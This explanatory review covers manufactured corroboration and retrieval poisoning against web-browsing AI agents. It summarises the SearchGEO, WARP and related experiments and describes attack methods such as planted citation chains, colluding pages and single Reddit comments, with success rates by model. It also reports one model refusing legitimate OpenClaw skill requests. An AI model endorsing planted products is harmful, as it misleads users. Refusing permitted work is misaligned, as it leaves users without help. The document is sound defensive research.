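# Defences against manufactured corroboration in web-browsing AI agents

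## When agreement between websites is evidence, and how it can be faked

A web-browsing AI agent uses a large language model to search the web and read pages for a user, then answers a question or carries out a task. Any single page may be wrong, so an agent often treats agreement between several sites as evidence for a claim. People do the same, and it is often sound. It fails when one party has arranged the agreement between sources that look independent, which is called manufactured corroboration. Sources are independent when they gathered their information separately, so that an error in one does not cause the same error in another.

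Suppose a user asks an agent to recommend a wristband that measures blood sugar. The search returns a page from what looks like a health institute, an article on a gadget-news site and a forum thread. One marketing firm wrote all three to praise the same brand, which does not exist. The user sees a confident recommendation with three links under it.

Chinese state television staged an example of faked agreement in March 2026. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working at the broadcaster's request made up a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a blood-sugar test. The insider used software openly on sale in China to produce and spread reviews by fictional consumers and endorsements by nonexistent experts. A popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several platforms were three days later. China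 Daily's account differs slightly, reporting that more than a dozen promotional articles were used and that two mainstream models recommended the product within hours. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a similar trick, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

These demonstrations show that planted praise can end up in a recommendation, but they do not isolate the effect of agreement between websites. China Media Project does not say whether the Apollo-9 articles were on separate domains, and a single article might have been enough for a product that nobody else had written about.

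### Where outsiders' text enters the agent's work

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a search agent runs. The user submits a task in ordinary language. At each step, the agent either sends one or more queries to a search engine or stops and writes an answer from everything it has collected. For each query, the search engine returns a ranked list of results with up to four parts each: the web address, the title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where the software can extract it, the text of the page. The agent reads these results before deciding whether to search again. An agent that drives a full browser also opens pages and follows the links on them.

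Outsiders write nearly all of this material. A site's owner chooses the domain name, writes the title and the page, and can often influence the snippet through a description in the page's code. When the model writes its answer, its context (the text it works from) contains both the user's request and the outsiders' text. The user usually sees only the answer, whereas someone reading an ordinary list of search results would see the sites and might notice that one looked odd.

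Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish pages but cannot change the search engine's ranking, take over government or university sites, or see the agent's private instructions. They also assume that at least one planted page appears in the results for each query the attacker has targeted, including follow-up searches that the agent is likely to make. When the brand is invented, a cautious agent that searches for "Apollo-9 problems" may just find more of the attacker's pages, because the brand is a data void, a subject on which a search returns little or nothing except what an interested party has published.

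### Commands and false statements

An outsider can misuse this channel by planting commands or by lying. In an instruction injection, commonly called an indirect prompt injection, a web page contains text that orders the agent to do something, such as ignoring the user's request and sending money to a stranger. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One also orders the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an instruction injection. The other promises a refund of 90 per cent after three days. This promise contains no order, but it could still bring an agent that is looking for the cheapest ticket to the same checkout page.

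Much of the work on defending agents concerns the commands. Developers train models to notice when a retrieved document contains instructions that the user did not give. A filter of this kind can catch the order to ignore competitors because its wording is an instruction. It can't identify the refund promise as malicious from the wording, since an honest airline could publish the same sentence. The promise is malicious because of the seller's later conduct, which the page does not show. Schlichtkrull points to earlier research in which neither people nor software could reliably tell true claims from false ones by their surface form. A filter strict enough to block the refund promise would also block honest offers. This would be a false rejection, in which a defence makes the agent dismiss a true claim or a legitimate source.

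The developer also can't solve the problem by making the agent harder to persuade in general, because an agent that never changed its answer after reading a page would have no reason to search. Schlichtkrull's remedy is to have the agent behave like a fact-checker, looking for further evidence and assessing how far it can trust each source. This is good advice for dealing with a lone false statement, but an attacker who manufactures corroboration has prepared for it by writing the further evidence that the agent will find.

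### What agreement is worth

Agreement counts as evidence because several people who look into a matter separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that any one report affirms a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, one such report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to about 0.88.

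The 64 depends on independence. Let *d* be the chance that all *n* reports have a shared origin, meaning a single report, author or organiser from which they all derive. If they do, they are worth one report between them. The factor by which the reader should multiply the odds is then

[*d* · 0.8 + (1 − *d*) · 0.8ⁿ] / [*d* · 0.2 + (1 − *d*) · 0.2ⁿ].

For three reports and *d* = 0.1, this gives 0.5408/0.0272, or about 20. Allowing a one-in-ten chance of shared origin cuts the factor by more than two-thirds because it increases the denominator. Three independent reports would all affirm a false claim 8 times in 1,000, while three reports with a shared origin would do so 200 times in 1,000, the same rate as a single report. Weighted by their probabilities, the shared-origin case adds 20 in 1,000 to the denominator and the independent case adds about 7. When three sites agree on a false claim,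 a shared origin is therefore the likelier explanation.

The formula still gives the shared origin the reliability of an ordinary report, which suits an honest news agency better than a marketer, who publishes the praise whether or not the product exists. Replacing both the 0.8 and the 0.2 beside *d* with 1 represents the marketer's behaviour. With the same one-in-ten suspicion, the factor then falls from 64 to about 5, only slightly more than a single ordinary report would give.

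| Chance that the three reports share an origin | Factor if the origin is an ordinary reporter | Resulting probability | Factor if the origin is a marketer | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.88 | 64 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 0.85 | 29 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.69 | 5.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.10 |

*Illustrative figures for three agreeing reports and a starting probability of 0.1.*

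Adding more sites does not make up for this loss. If the possible shared origin is an ordinary reporter and *d* = 0.1, the factor peaks at about 21 with four reports and falls to about 9 with ten. If ten independent investigators each affirm a true claim four times in five, they will all affirm it only about one time in nine, so unanimity among ten is a sign that they were not independent. This holds only if the agent also sees the reports that dissent or do not address the claim. A search for a brand's name mostly returns pages that mention the brand, so the agent can easily overlook the sites that don't.

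The agent has to judge agreement without being given a value for *d*. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), says that a model cannot reliably tell whether apparent agreement across sites reflects a real consensus. He correctly identifies the missing quantity, but his claim is probably too strong to apply to every model, since Chen and colleagues found that between none and nearly a third of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

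### The second copy of the newspaper

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates the error of treating copies of a source as independent confirmation. In remark 265, someone checks a remembered train time by calling to mind a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that a mental image cannot confirm the memory if nobody can test whether the image is correct. He compares this to a person who would "buy several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that the news in it was true. The newspaper is a bracketed aside in a discussion of memory and private justification, but the comparison fits web pages well. A second copy can reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, and so confirm what the newspaper printed, but it cannot show whether the story is true.

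Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, puts the same idea in mathematical form. He asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is reasonable to side with the larger camp. He gives two cases that cast doubt on relying on numbers. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a listener hears a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically from the same source. The number of people who agree doesn't seem to add any evidence in either case.

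To show why, Goldman takes two people, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. The factor by which their joint belief should change a listener's odds is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)].

The left-hand ratio is how much X's word counts as evidence alone, and the right-hand ratio is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true, Goldman argues, if Y goes along with X on only 80 or 40 per cent of occasions, so long as that percentage is the same for X's true beliefs as for X's false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A website that chooses which press releases to reprint by length or by fee is one too, even though its selectiveness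 makes it look like an editor.

Y's agreement with X is evidence when Y would have had some chance of noticing if X had been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief without relying on X, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that runs a separate experiment. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for flaws that X had not considered, and found that the reasons held up. So a reviewer who reads about a wristband elsewhere, buys one and tests it is a partly independent source, even if the review links to the earlier article. A link shows that the writer knew of the earlier page, but not whether the writer checked anything.

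John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without reason to think otherwise, one may treat experts' opinions as independent and count how many agree. Goldman rejected this default because people in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party. The same disagreement applies to an agent that finds three sites in agreement and knows nothing else about them. If it follows Pollock, it multiplies its odds by 64. Goldman's position is stronger on the web, where press releases and paid promotion are widespread, but he gives no number to use instead.

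Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He sees consequences for rumours in particular. People who decide whether to pass on a rumour may hold back some of the sillier ones, and if they do, the spread of a rumour among them is weak evidence for it. In the formula above, the right-hand ratio would then be slightly over 1. A marketer who writes all three pages does no such filtering, so this dispute does not affect the case of manufactured corroboration.

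### One party, many names

The same problem arises in peer-to-peer systems, in which computers belonging to many people store files or do calculations for one another. Redundancy protects these systems from hostile members: copies of a file go on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, pointed out that this protection depends on being able to count owners. He distinguished an entity, the actual party on the network, from an identity, the name under which a party appears. In what he called a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities, so the system may hand every copy of the file to the same party.

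He proved that, without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system could meet. If every newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as a hundred members. If newcomers solve the puzzle at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number of members. Letting established members vouch for new ones does not help either, since a party that already controls enough accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

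Websites have a central naming system, coordinated by ICANN, which Douceur mentions among the authorities that some computer systems implicitly rely on to establish identity. The system ensures that each domain name has only one holder at a time, but it doesn't limit how many names a holder can have. Anyone can register ten domains for about ten times the low price of one.

Three terms describe where one site ends and another begins. A domain is a name in the internet's naming system, such as example.com or news.example.com. The registrable domain is the part that one party registers, which is example.com in both cases. Browsers identify it using the Public Suffix List, a shared catalogue of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which people can register names. The list also includes the domains of some hosting services, such as github.io, so each customer's subdomain counts as a separate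 registrable domain, often at no cost to the customer. Browsers isolate content by origin, a narrower unit that combines the scheme (such as HTTPS), the host and the port (the number that identifies a service on the host). Pages at news.example.com and shop.example.com have different origins but the same registrable domain.

Engineers drew these boundaries to keep code and data apart, so that a script on a games site cannot read a bank balance in another tab. Counting domains can therefore overstate or understate the number of independent sources. One firm can own three registrable domains and publish the same invented story on all of them. Two newspapers with different owners can honestly print the same agency report, though only one reporter gathered the facts. Meanwhile, a forum on a single registrable domain may hold posts by twenty strangers who each bought the product. Such posts are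 user-generated content, which members of the public place on someone else's site, and an attacker with several accounts can fake them too.

A developer can have the software notify an agent at every cross-domain transition, a step from a page on one registrable domain to a page on another. The notice would be accurate, but it would be identical for three honest reviewers and for one firm with three domains, so by itself it gives the agent no information about *d*. It might still help if it prompts the agent to ask who is behind each page, but it might do harm if the agent treats each new domain as an independent source. Almost any ordinary search leads across several domains, so the notice could also slow the agent down or make it distrust good sources.

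### Four ways to build false agreement

The easiest way to fake agreement is to post the same article, word for word, on several sites. Newspapers that carry the same agency report innocently produce the same pattern, and text-comparison software can detect the match in both cases. Matching pages count as at most one report, and the match doesn't show whether that report is true.

Rewriting takes more care. Each page makes the same claims in different words, perhaps in a different order and under another author's name, and language models have made this work almost free. A comparison of wording may now miss the connection. What tends to survive is the content: the same selection of facts, the same figures, and above all the same mistakes, because two writers who worked separately would seldom make an identical odd error. (Research on news copying deals with how well software can detect such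 traces.)

In a citation chain, pages openly cite one another. Chen and colleagues build one from a page that imitates an authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both. This resembles Douceur's problem of vouching, since each planted page makes another look more credible. Scholars also routinely cite one another, and a review that cites an institute may also be based on the reviewer's own tests. An agent can follow the links back to the first page and check what evidence it gives. It then has to judge whether any later writer added something or only repeated the claim.

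Collusion leaves the fewest traces, because distinct sources coordinate on the same false claim without copying one another's text. The sources may be people paid by a client or characters invented by one writer. Chen and colleagues imitate the pattern with an institutional page, a news item and a forum post that each support the target product and never mention one another. The pages share no passages and have no links to a common source. Three honest reviewers who had tested a good product would produce pages that fit the same pattern, so an agent that rejected every such set would also discard the best evidence on the web. The agent has to look for clues outside the text, such as pages that all appeared in the same week, domains with the same registrant, or a product that no shop sells.

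## The SearchGEO experiments on fake agreement in search results

Chen and colleagues built a test framework called SearchGEO to measure how often planted pages change what a search agent recommends. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will mention them. The attacker wants the agent to endorse an invented product or service, so an attack does not succeed if the planted page merely appears in the search results or if the agent mentions the product only to warn against it.

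### How the test works

The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology. One is about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the attacker wants the agent to say that an invented supplement, GlucoBalance Pro, is clinically proven to manage blood sugar. The researchers checked the reference answer to each question against authoritative sources such as the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. In 14 tasks, an invented brand shared its name with a real product, so the researchers renamed it to prevent models from accepting or rejecting it because the name was familiar.

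The SearchGEO experiments inserted fabricated entries into the agent's search results through a proxy, a program between the agent and the search engine, without putting any planted pages on the live web. The proxy held ten saved Google results for each query and replaced some of them with the fabricated entries. An attack with one page took the top place, and an attack with three pages took the top three, leaving seven genuine results. The first search in every attacked task returned the fabricated entries. Later searches also returned them if they resembled a query that the attacker had targeted, while unrelated searches went to live Google and returned no fabricated entries.

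This design assumes that the attacker's pages reach the top of the results. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their figures as estimates for a controlled environment, since a fixed set of saved results leaves out competition for ranking and the effect of fresh pages. About 30% of the genuine results contained only a snippet, because the page was behind a paywall or blocked automated reading, so the planted pages may have looked more complete than the genuine ones.

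Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested placement on live services. The researchers posted about an invented concept on public platforms, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited it within seven days. No platform cited the pages that the researchers hosted themselves, even after 40 posts and a week of waiting. These subjects had little or no competition, whereas an attacker in SearchGEO has to displace genuine pages about diabetes or password managers. Assuming placement therefore looks reasonable for user-generated content on an established site, but generous for three new domains that all reach the top at once.

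The researchers tested thirteen models. Each model answered the 44 questions once with clean search results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 308 cases per model, including 264 attacks. The attack success rate is the share of those 264 cases in which the answer endorsed the attacker's product. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged every answer and counted a recommendation as an endorsement even if it came with advice to consult a professional. No model endorsed an invented product in the 572 clean runs, after the researchers corrected one judging error.

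### Commands fail and false evidence works

Chen and colleagues define five attack modes but test six conditions, because they ran the hidden-text mode in two versions, one with a command and one with a false statement.

| Attack | What the agent receives | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | A page with an instruction to the agent that human visitors cannot see | 0.3% |
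| Hidden statement | The same page, with a false factual claim in place of the instruction | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search summary that promotes the product, above a neutral page that never mentions it | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or an expert | 14.2% |
| Parallel agreement | Three pages of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8% |
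| Citation chain | An authority page and two others that cite it | 37.2% |

Hidden commands almost never worked, which suggests that developers have had some success in training models to ignore instructions in web pages. The same training gives little protection against false evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 1 of 44 cases when the hidden text was a command and in 8 of 44 when it was a statement hidden in the same way. The other models mostly ignored both versions, so this contrast rests on one model, but it fits Schlichtkrull's argument that a defence against commands does not stop false claims.

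The two attacks that fake agreement were the most successful. The citation chain beat parallel agreement by 12 points on average, but it is hard to say why, because the chain adds both a stronger authority and a set of cross-references, and no condition in the experiment tests one without the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they will endorse an unfamiliar product, but the cross-references could equally explain the difference.

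### Differences between models

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Parallel agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
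| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Attack success rates in SearchGEO, from Chen and colleagues. The column for all attacks also includes the hidden-text and snippet conditions.*

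The overall rate makes the vulnerable models look safer than they are, because the average includes three conditions in which the attack rarely works. Gemini 3 Flash has an overall rate of 31.4% but endorsed the product in nearly three-quarters of cases when three parallel pages agreed.

Parallel agreement beat the citation chain on Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues suggest that an obvious appeal to authority can prompt a model to check, while plain agreement gives it nothing odd to check. But with 44 cases in each cell, one case is worth 2.3 points. Parallel agreement led by three cases on Gemini 3 Flash and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the citation chain led by a large margin on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap for Kimi K2.6, with 1 success for parallel agreement and 13 for the chain, is much harder to attribute to chance.

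The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject. Across all models, it succeeded in 65.7% of consumer-technology cases, 42.0% of legal cases, 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of finance cases. Models may have stronger priors about what counts as sound medical or financial advice than about which password manager to buy, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never endorsed a planted product. It often searched again, averaging 2.3 searches per case, and flagged some planted pages as possibly coordinated before answering from the rest. So a model can flag suspicious agreement from the search results alone, without any notice about domains. GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well with 1.4 searches per case. Chen and colleagues infer that the GPT models rely more on what they learned in training than on what they find. DeepSeek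 V4 Pro searched the most, at 4.9 searches per case, but still endorsed the planted product in 9.1% of attacks, so more searching alone did not protect it.

Some failed attacks still changed the answer. The judge scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim, and the researchers subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer. The resulting difference was at least 0.3 in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks and 8.8% of failed parallel-agreement attacks. Including these cases with the successes raises the share of affected answers from 37% to about 47% for citation chains and from 25% to about 31% for parallel agreement. Part of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, since 2.5% of failed hidden-command attacks reached the same threshold.

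Asking a model to review its own answer may not reveal the damage. On consumer-technology questions where the attack had succeeded, models gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told about the attack, gave the same answers 0.30.

GPT-5.4-mini judged the responses behind all these scores, and it was also one of the models under test. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of the cases in which GPT-5.4-mini was tested, and the two judges agreed perfectly. But GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed the product in only 2 of its 264 attack cases, so the check is little evidence of how reliably it judged the other 457 endorsements in the experiment. GPT-5.4-mini had also written the planted pages. Having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of them changed at most one result, but the researchers again tested only GPT-5.4-mini, which resisted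 nearly every attack. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for such errors to explain, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain.

### One, two and three sources

In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages to measure how much each extra page contributes, which the comparison between attacks does not show. One page from the parallel set succeeded in 39% of cases, two pages in 55% and three in 77%. The citation chain also became more effective with each added page. When they instead repeated one forged institutional page two or three times, the success rate stayed roughly flat. The repeated pages pushed out as many genuine results as the distinct ones did, so the loss of genuine results does not explain the rise with distinct pages.

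The position of the pages in the search results made no clear difference. Three parallel pages succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, and chance could easily produce a spread of that size (p = 0.27). The test may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. In the main experiment, three parallel pages at the top succeeded in 72.7% of cases with the same model, which gives some idea of how much the figures vary between runs.

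Chen and colleagues conclude that the diversity of sources drives success. Their distinct pages, though, differed in type, author and wording as well as address, while the repeated page had one type, one author and one text. The success rates for a single page also differed, at 27% for a forged-authority page in the main experiment and 39% for a page from the parallel set. A forum thread in which several customers praise a product may also persuade a model because it adds details that the institutional page lacks.

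The test therefore does not isolate the effect of domains. That would require showing the same text at one address and at three, and showing three different texts at one address. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) separates outlet from wording more cleanly by comparing identical reports from three outlets with identical reports from one. The distinction matters for a notice that tells the agent it has moved to another domain. Such a notice could make the false agreement look stronger if the number of addresses persuaded Gemini 3 Flash, but it would not remove the cause if the model was persuaded by the variety of wording and detail.

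Other experiments suggest that repetition is not always harmless. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions from supplied documents, and rephrased versions of one document changed their answers more often than distinct documents did. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that they preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. SearchGEO tested repetition on only one model, using exact copies of a page that already looked authoritative. Its finding that repetition had little effect may not hold for rewritten copies.

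Some agents may also ignore a page's web address, even when it belongs to a notorious site. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool of 12 agent systems with a program that wrote one document for each search. To make a document look untrustworthy, the program gave it a suspicious style and an address from a list of misleading and fake websites, but kept its facts correct. Several open-weight agents still answered confidently from such documents. These agents used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest systems.

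### An instruction to check independence

Chen and colleagues also tried a defence prompt, a set of instructions placed before the agent's task. They based it on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. The prompt ranks types of evidence in five tiers and tells the agent to check whether domains are authentic, to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and to treat everything from the web as potentially hostile.

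| Model | All attacks | Parallel agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

*Attack success rates without and with the defence prompt.*

The prompt reduced the success of parallel agreement by 18 to 23 points on all three models, even though that attack's three seemingly independent pages could satisfy the requirement for two or three independent sources. Other instructions, such as the one to treat web content as hostile, may have caused the drop, but the researchers did not test the parts of the prompt separately. The prompt reduced the success of the citation chain less, and not at all on Gemini 3 Flash. This is a poor result for an instruction about independence, since the pages in a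 chain openly cite their common source.

*SafeSearch* (2025), an earlier study with 300 test cases of unreliable search results, also found that reminding an agent to be careful gave limited protection.

The software around a model can also change the result. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the overall success rate fell to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 13.6% for MiniMax M2.7 but rose to 34.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini, the success rate of the forged-authority page rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A developer who adds a warning or a domain notice to an agent would therefore have to test it on each combination of model and software.

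The researchers did not measure how often the defence prompt made an agent dismiss a legitimate source, and in the main test they never showed a model three honest pages about a good but unfamiliar product. A model that refused to recommend any brand it had not seen in training could score 0.0% in SearchGEO, but it would be little help to someone looking for a new product.

### Refusing the real and installing the fake

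A smaller experiment did measure false rejections. It covered skills, which are add-ons that let an agent do a particular kind of task. A wrong recommendation is more dangerous here because the answer may include a command that installs the attacker's software. Chen and colleagues wrote ten high-stakes requests for OpenClaw skills and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, first with genuine search results and then with three planted pages that agreed on a nonexistent skill.

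GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer to all ten requests when the search results were genuine. With the planted pages, it accepted the fabricated skill all ten times and printed the installation command. Claude accepted none of the fabricated skills, but it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests when the results were genuine. In eight of those ten cases, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using an OpenClaw skill, although both were legitimate.

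Claude refused with or without the planted pages, so its refusals in this experiment can't be attributed to detecting false agreement. The stakes seem to have influenced its refusals. When the researchers changed four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw in all four but still gave no useful answer in three. It made no false rejections in 11 clean cases about another agent system and ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

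GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour was more general. In 18 attacks across OpenClaw and two other skill systems, it accepted 17 fabricated skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted all but two of 264 attacks in the main experiment. If it relies on what it learned in training, as the researchers suppose, that would explain the change, because it learned a good deal about antivirus programs but very little about recent agent skills, and so had no established answer to fall back on. The samples are small, and the researchers present the experiment as a study of how the failure happens, not how common it is.

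### True and false claims in poisoned results

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied a related problem without invented products. They call their threat model Adversarial Environmental Injection: an attacker alters what an agent's tools return, so that the agent works in a false environment. Their "breadth" attacks put false passages among an agent's search results. (Their "depth" attacks trap an agent in loops of fake academic citations and waste its time, whether or not it believes them.)

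The breadth experiments used 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims for testing fact-checking systems. Five agents judged whether each claim was true, with 1, 3 or 5 false passages among the 10 that a search returned. The share of wrong verdicts, excluding cases in which the agent declined to decide, was 7.9% with clean results. It rose to 40.2% with one false passage and 55.8% with three, but only to 57.9% with five.

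Most of the damage therefore came from the first false passage, and the average hardly changed after the third. In SearchGEO, by contrast, the third page raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash more than the second did. The two curves are not strictly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues varied the number of false passages without separating repetition from independent-looking sources. Their average also combines models that responded differently. Between three and five passages, the error rate of DeepSeek V3 rose from 50.7% to 66.2%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 43.3% to 36.2%.

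They later repeated the test on newer models with five false passages. The average error rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the original five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again did best, but its error rate of 26.3% was far from its perfect score in SearchGEO. In this test, half of the search results were false, compared with at most three in ten in SearchGEO, and the model had to judge a factual claim rather than make a recommendation. The error rate also leaves out undecided cases, which raises it for a cautious model. Even so, the result is good evidence that Claude's resistance to invented brands does not make it immune to false agreement in general.

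Agents also rejected true claims more often when the claims were hedged. Zhan and colleagues compared pairs of statements that differed only in whether the wording was hedged ("results suggest") or confident ("results prove"). Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when hedged and 6.8% when confident. Hedging made little difference to false claims, which agents got wrong 43.1% of the time when hedged and 45.7% when confident. The percentages imply only about 15 claims of each kind per agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it puts a carefully worded scientific page at a disadvantage against a confidently worded planted one.

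The same researchers ran a preliminary test of two simple defences and, unlike SearchGEO, measured how the defences affected tasks with clean inputs. Instructing agents to scrutinise whatever their tools returned cut the success rate of breadth attacks from 41% to 14%, but it also cut the share of clean tasks that agents completed from 83% to 54%. With a filter for statistically unusual text, the two figures were 22% and 48%. With both defences, they were 16% and 58%. The combination did better on clean tasks than either defence alone, which suggests that the figures are noisy. But noise is unlikely to explain all of a drop of 25 to 35 points, and few users would accept an agent that failed at so many tasks it could otherwise have done.

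## Cases where one planted page is enough

Defences against manufactured corroboration detect signs that one party is behind several agreeing pages. An attacker who plants a single page leaves no agreement to examine. A single planted page did harm in both SearchGEO and the tests by Zhan and colleagues. The more often one page is enough, the less any such defence can achieve, including a notice that the agent has moved to another domain.

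### One comment on a page that agents already read

The attacker first has to get the agent to read the page, a step that SearchGEO assumed had succeeded. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attacker who adds text to a page that agents already find. The attack, called Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), targets deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many searches and write a long report with citations.

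An agent can run dozens of searches without drawing on a wide range of sources, because most of the searches concern the same topic and the search engine keeps returning the same popular pages. This happens even when different users ask different questions about the topic. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups, such as how to cancel a Comcast contract, which antivirus program to buy and where to have brunch. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved held user-generated content, most of it on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. One product-comparison video on YouTube came up for 11 questions.

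The attacker first runs related questions and notes which editable pages appear repeatedly in the results. They then write a short passage in the style of the page that promotes a product, and make it suit the whole topic because they can't know how any user will phrase a question. They post the passage as a comment or an edit. In one of the paper's examples, a single sentence on a Reddit thread recommends Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that does not exist. In its report, Co-STORM called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

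The researchers used software to add the text to a search result on its way to the agent, and posted nothing on the live web. The software did this only when the search engine had returned the target page on its own. In the main test, it added about 13 words to a snippet of about 25.

| Agent | Pages altered | Runs in which the agent received an altered page | Share of those runs in which the report named the product | Share of all runs in which the report named the product |
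|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

*Results of adding about 13 words to search snippets, from Zhang and colleagues.*

In the paper's results, a single altered page put the product's name into 22–37% of all reports, and into 38–51% of reports from runs in which the agent received the page. The abstract gives the higher range as the success rate but describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Naming the product is an easier test than endorsing it, which is the test SearchGEO used, because a report that named the product as a warning would count. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so the figures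 may not carry over to current models.

On STORM and OmniThink, the second and third planted pages helped mainly by raising the chance that the agent received at least one. On Co-STORM, most of the increase came from reports naming the product more often once the agent had received a planted page.

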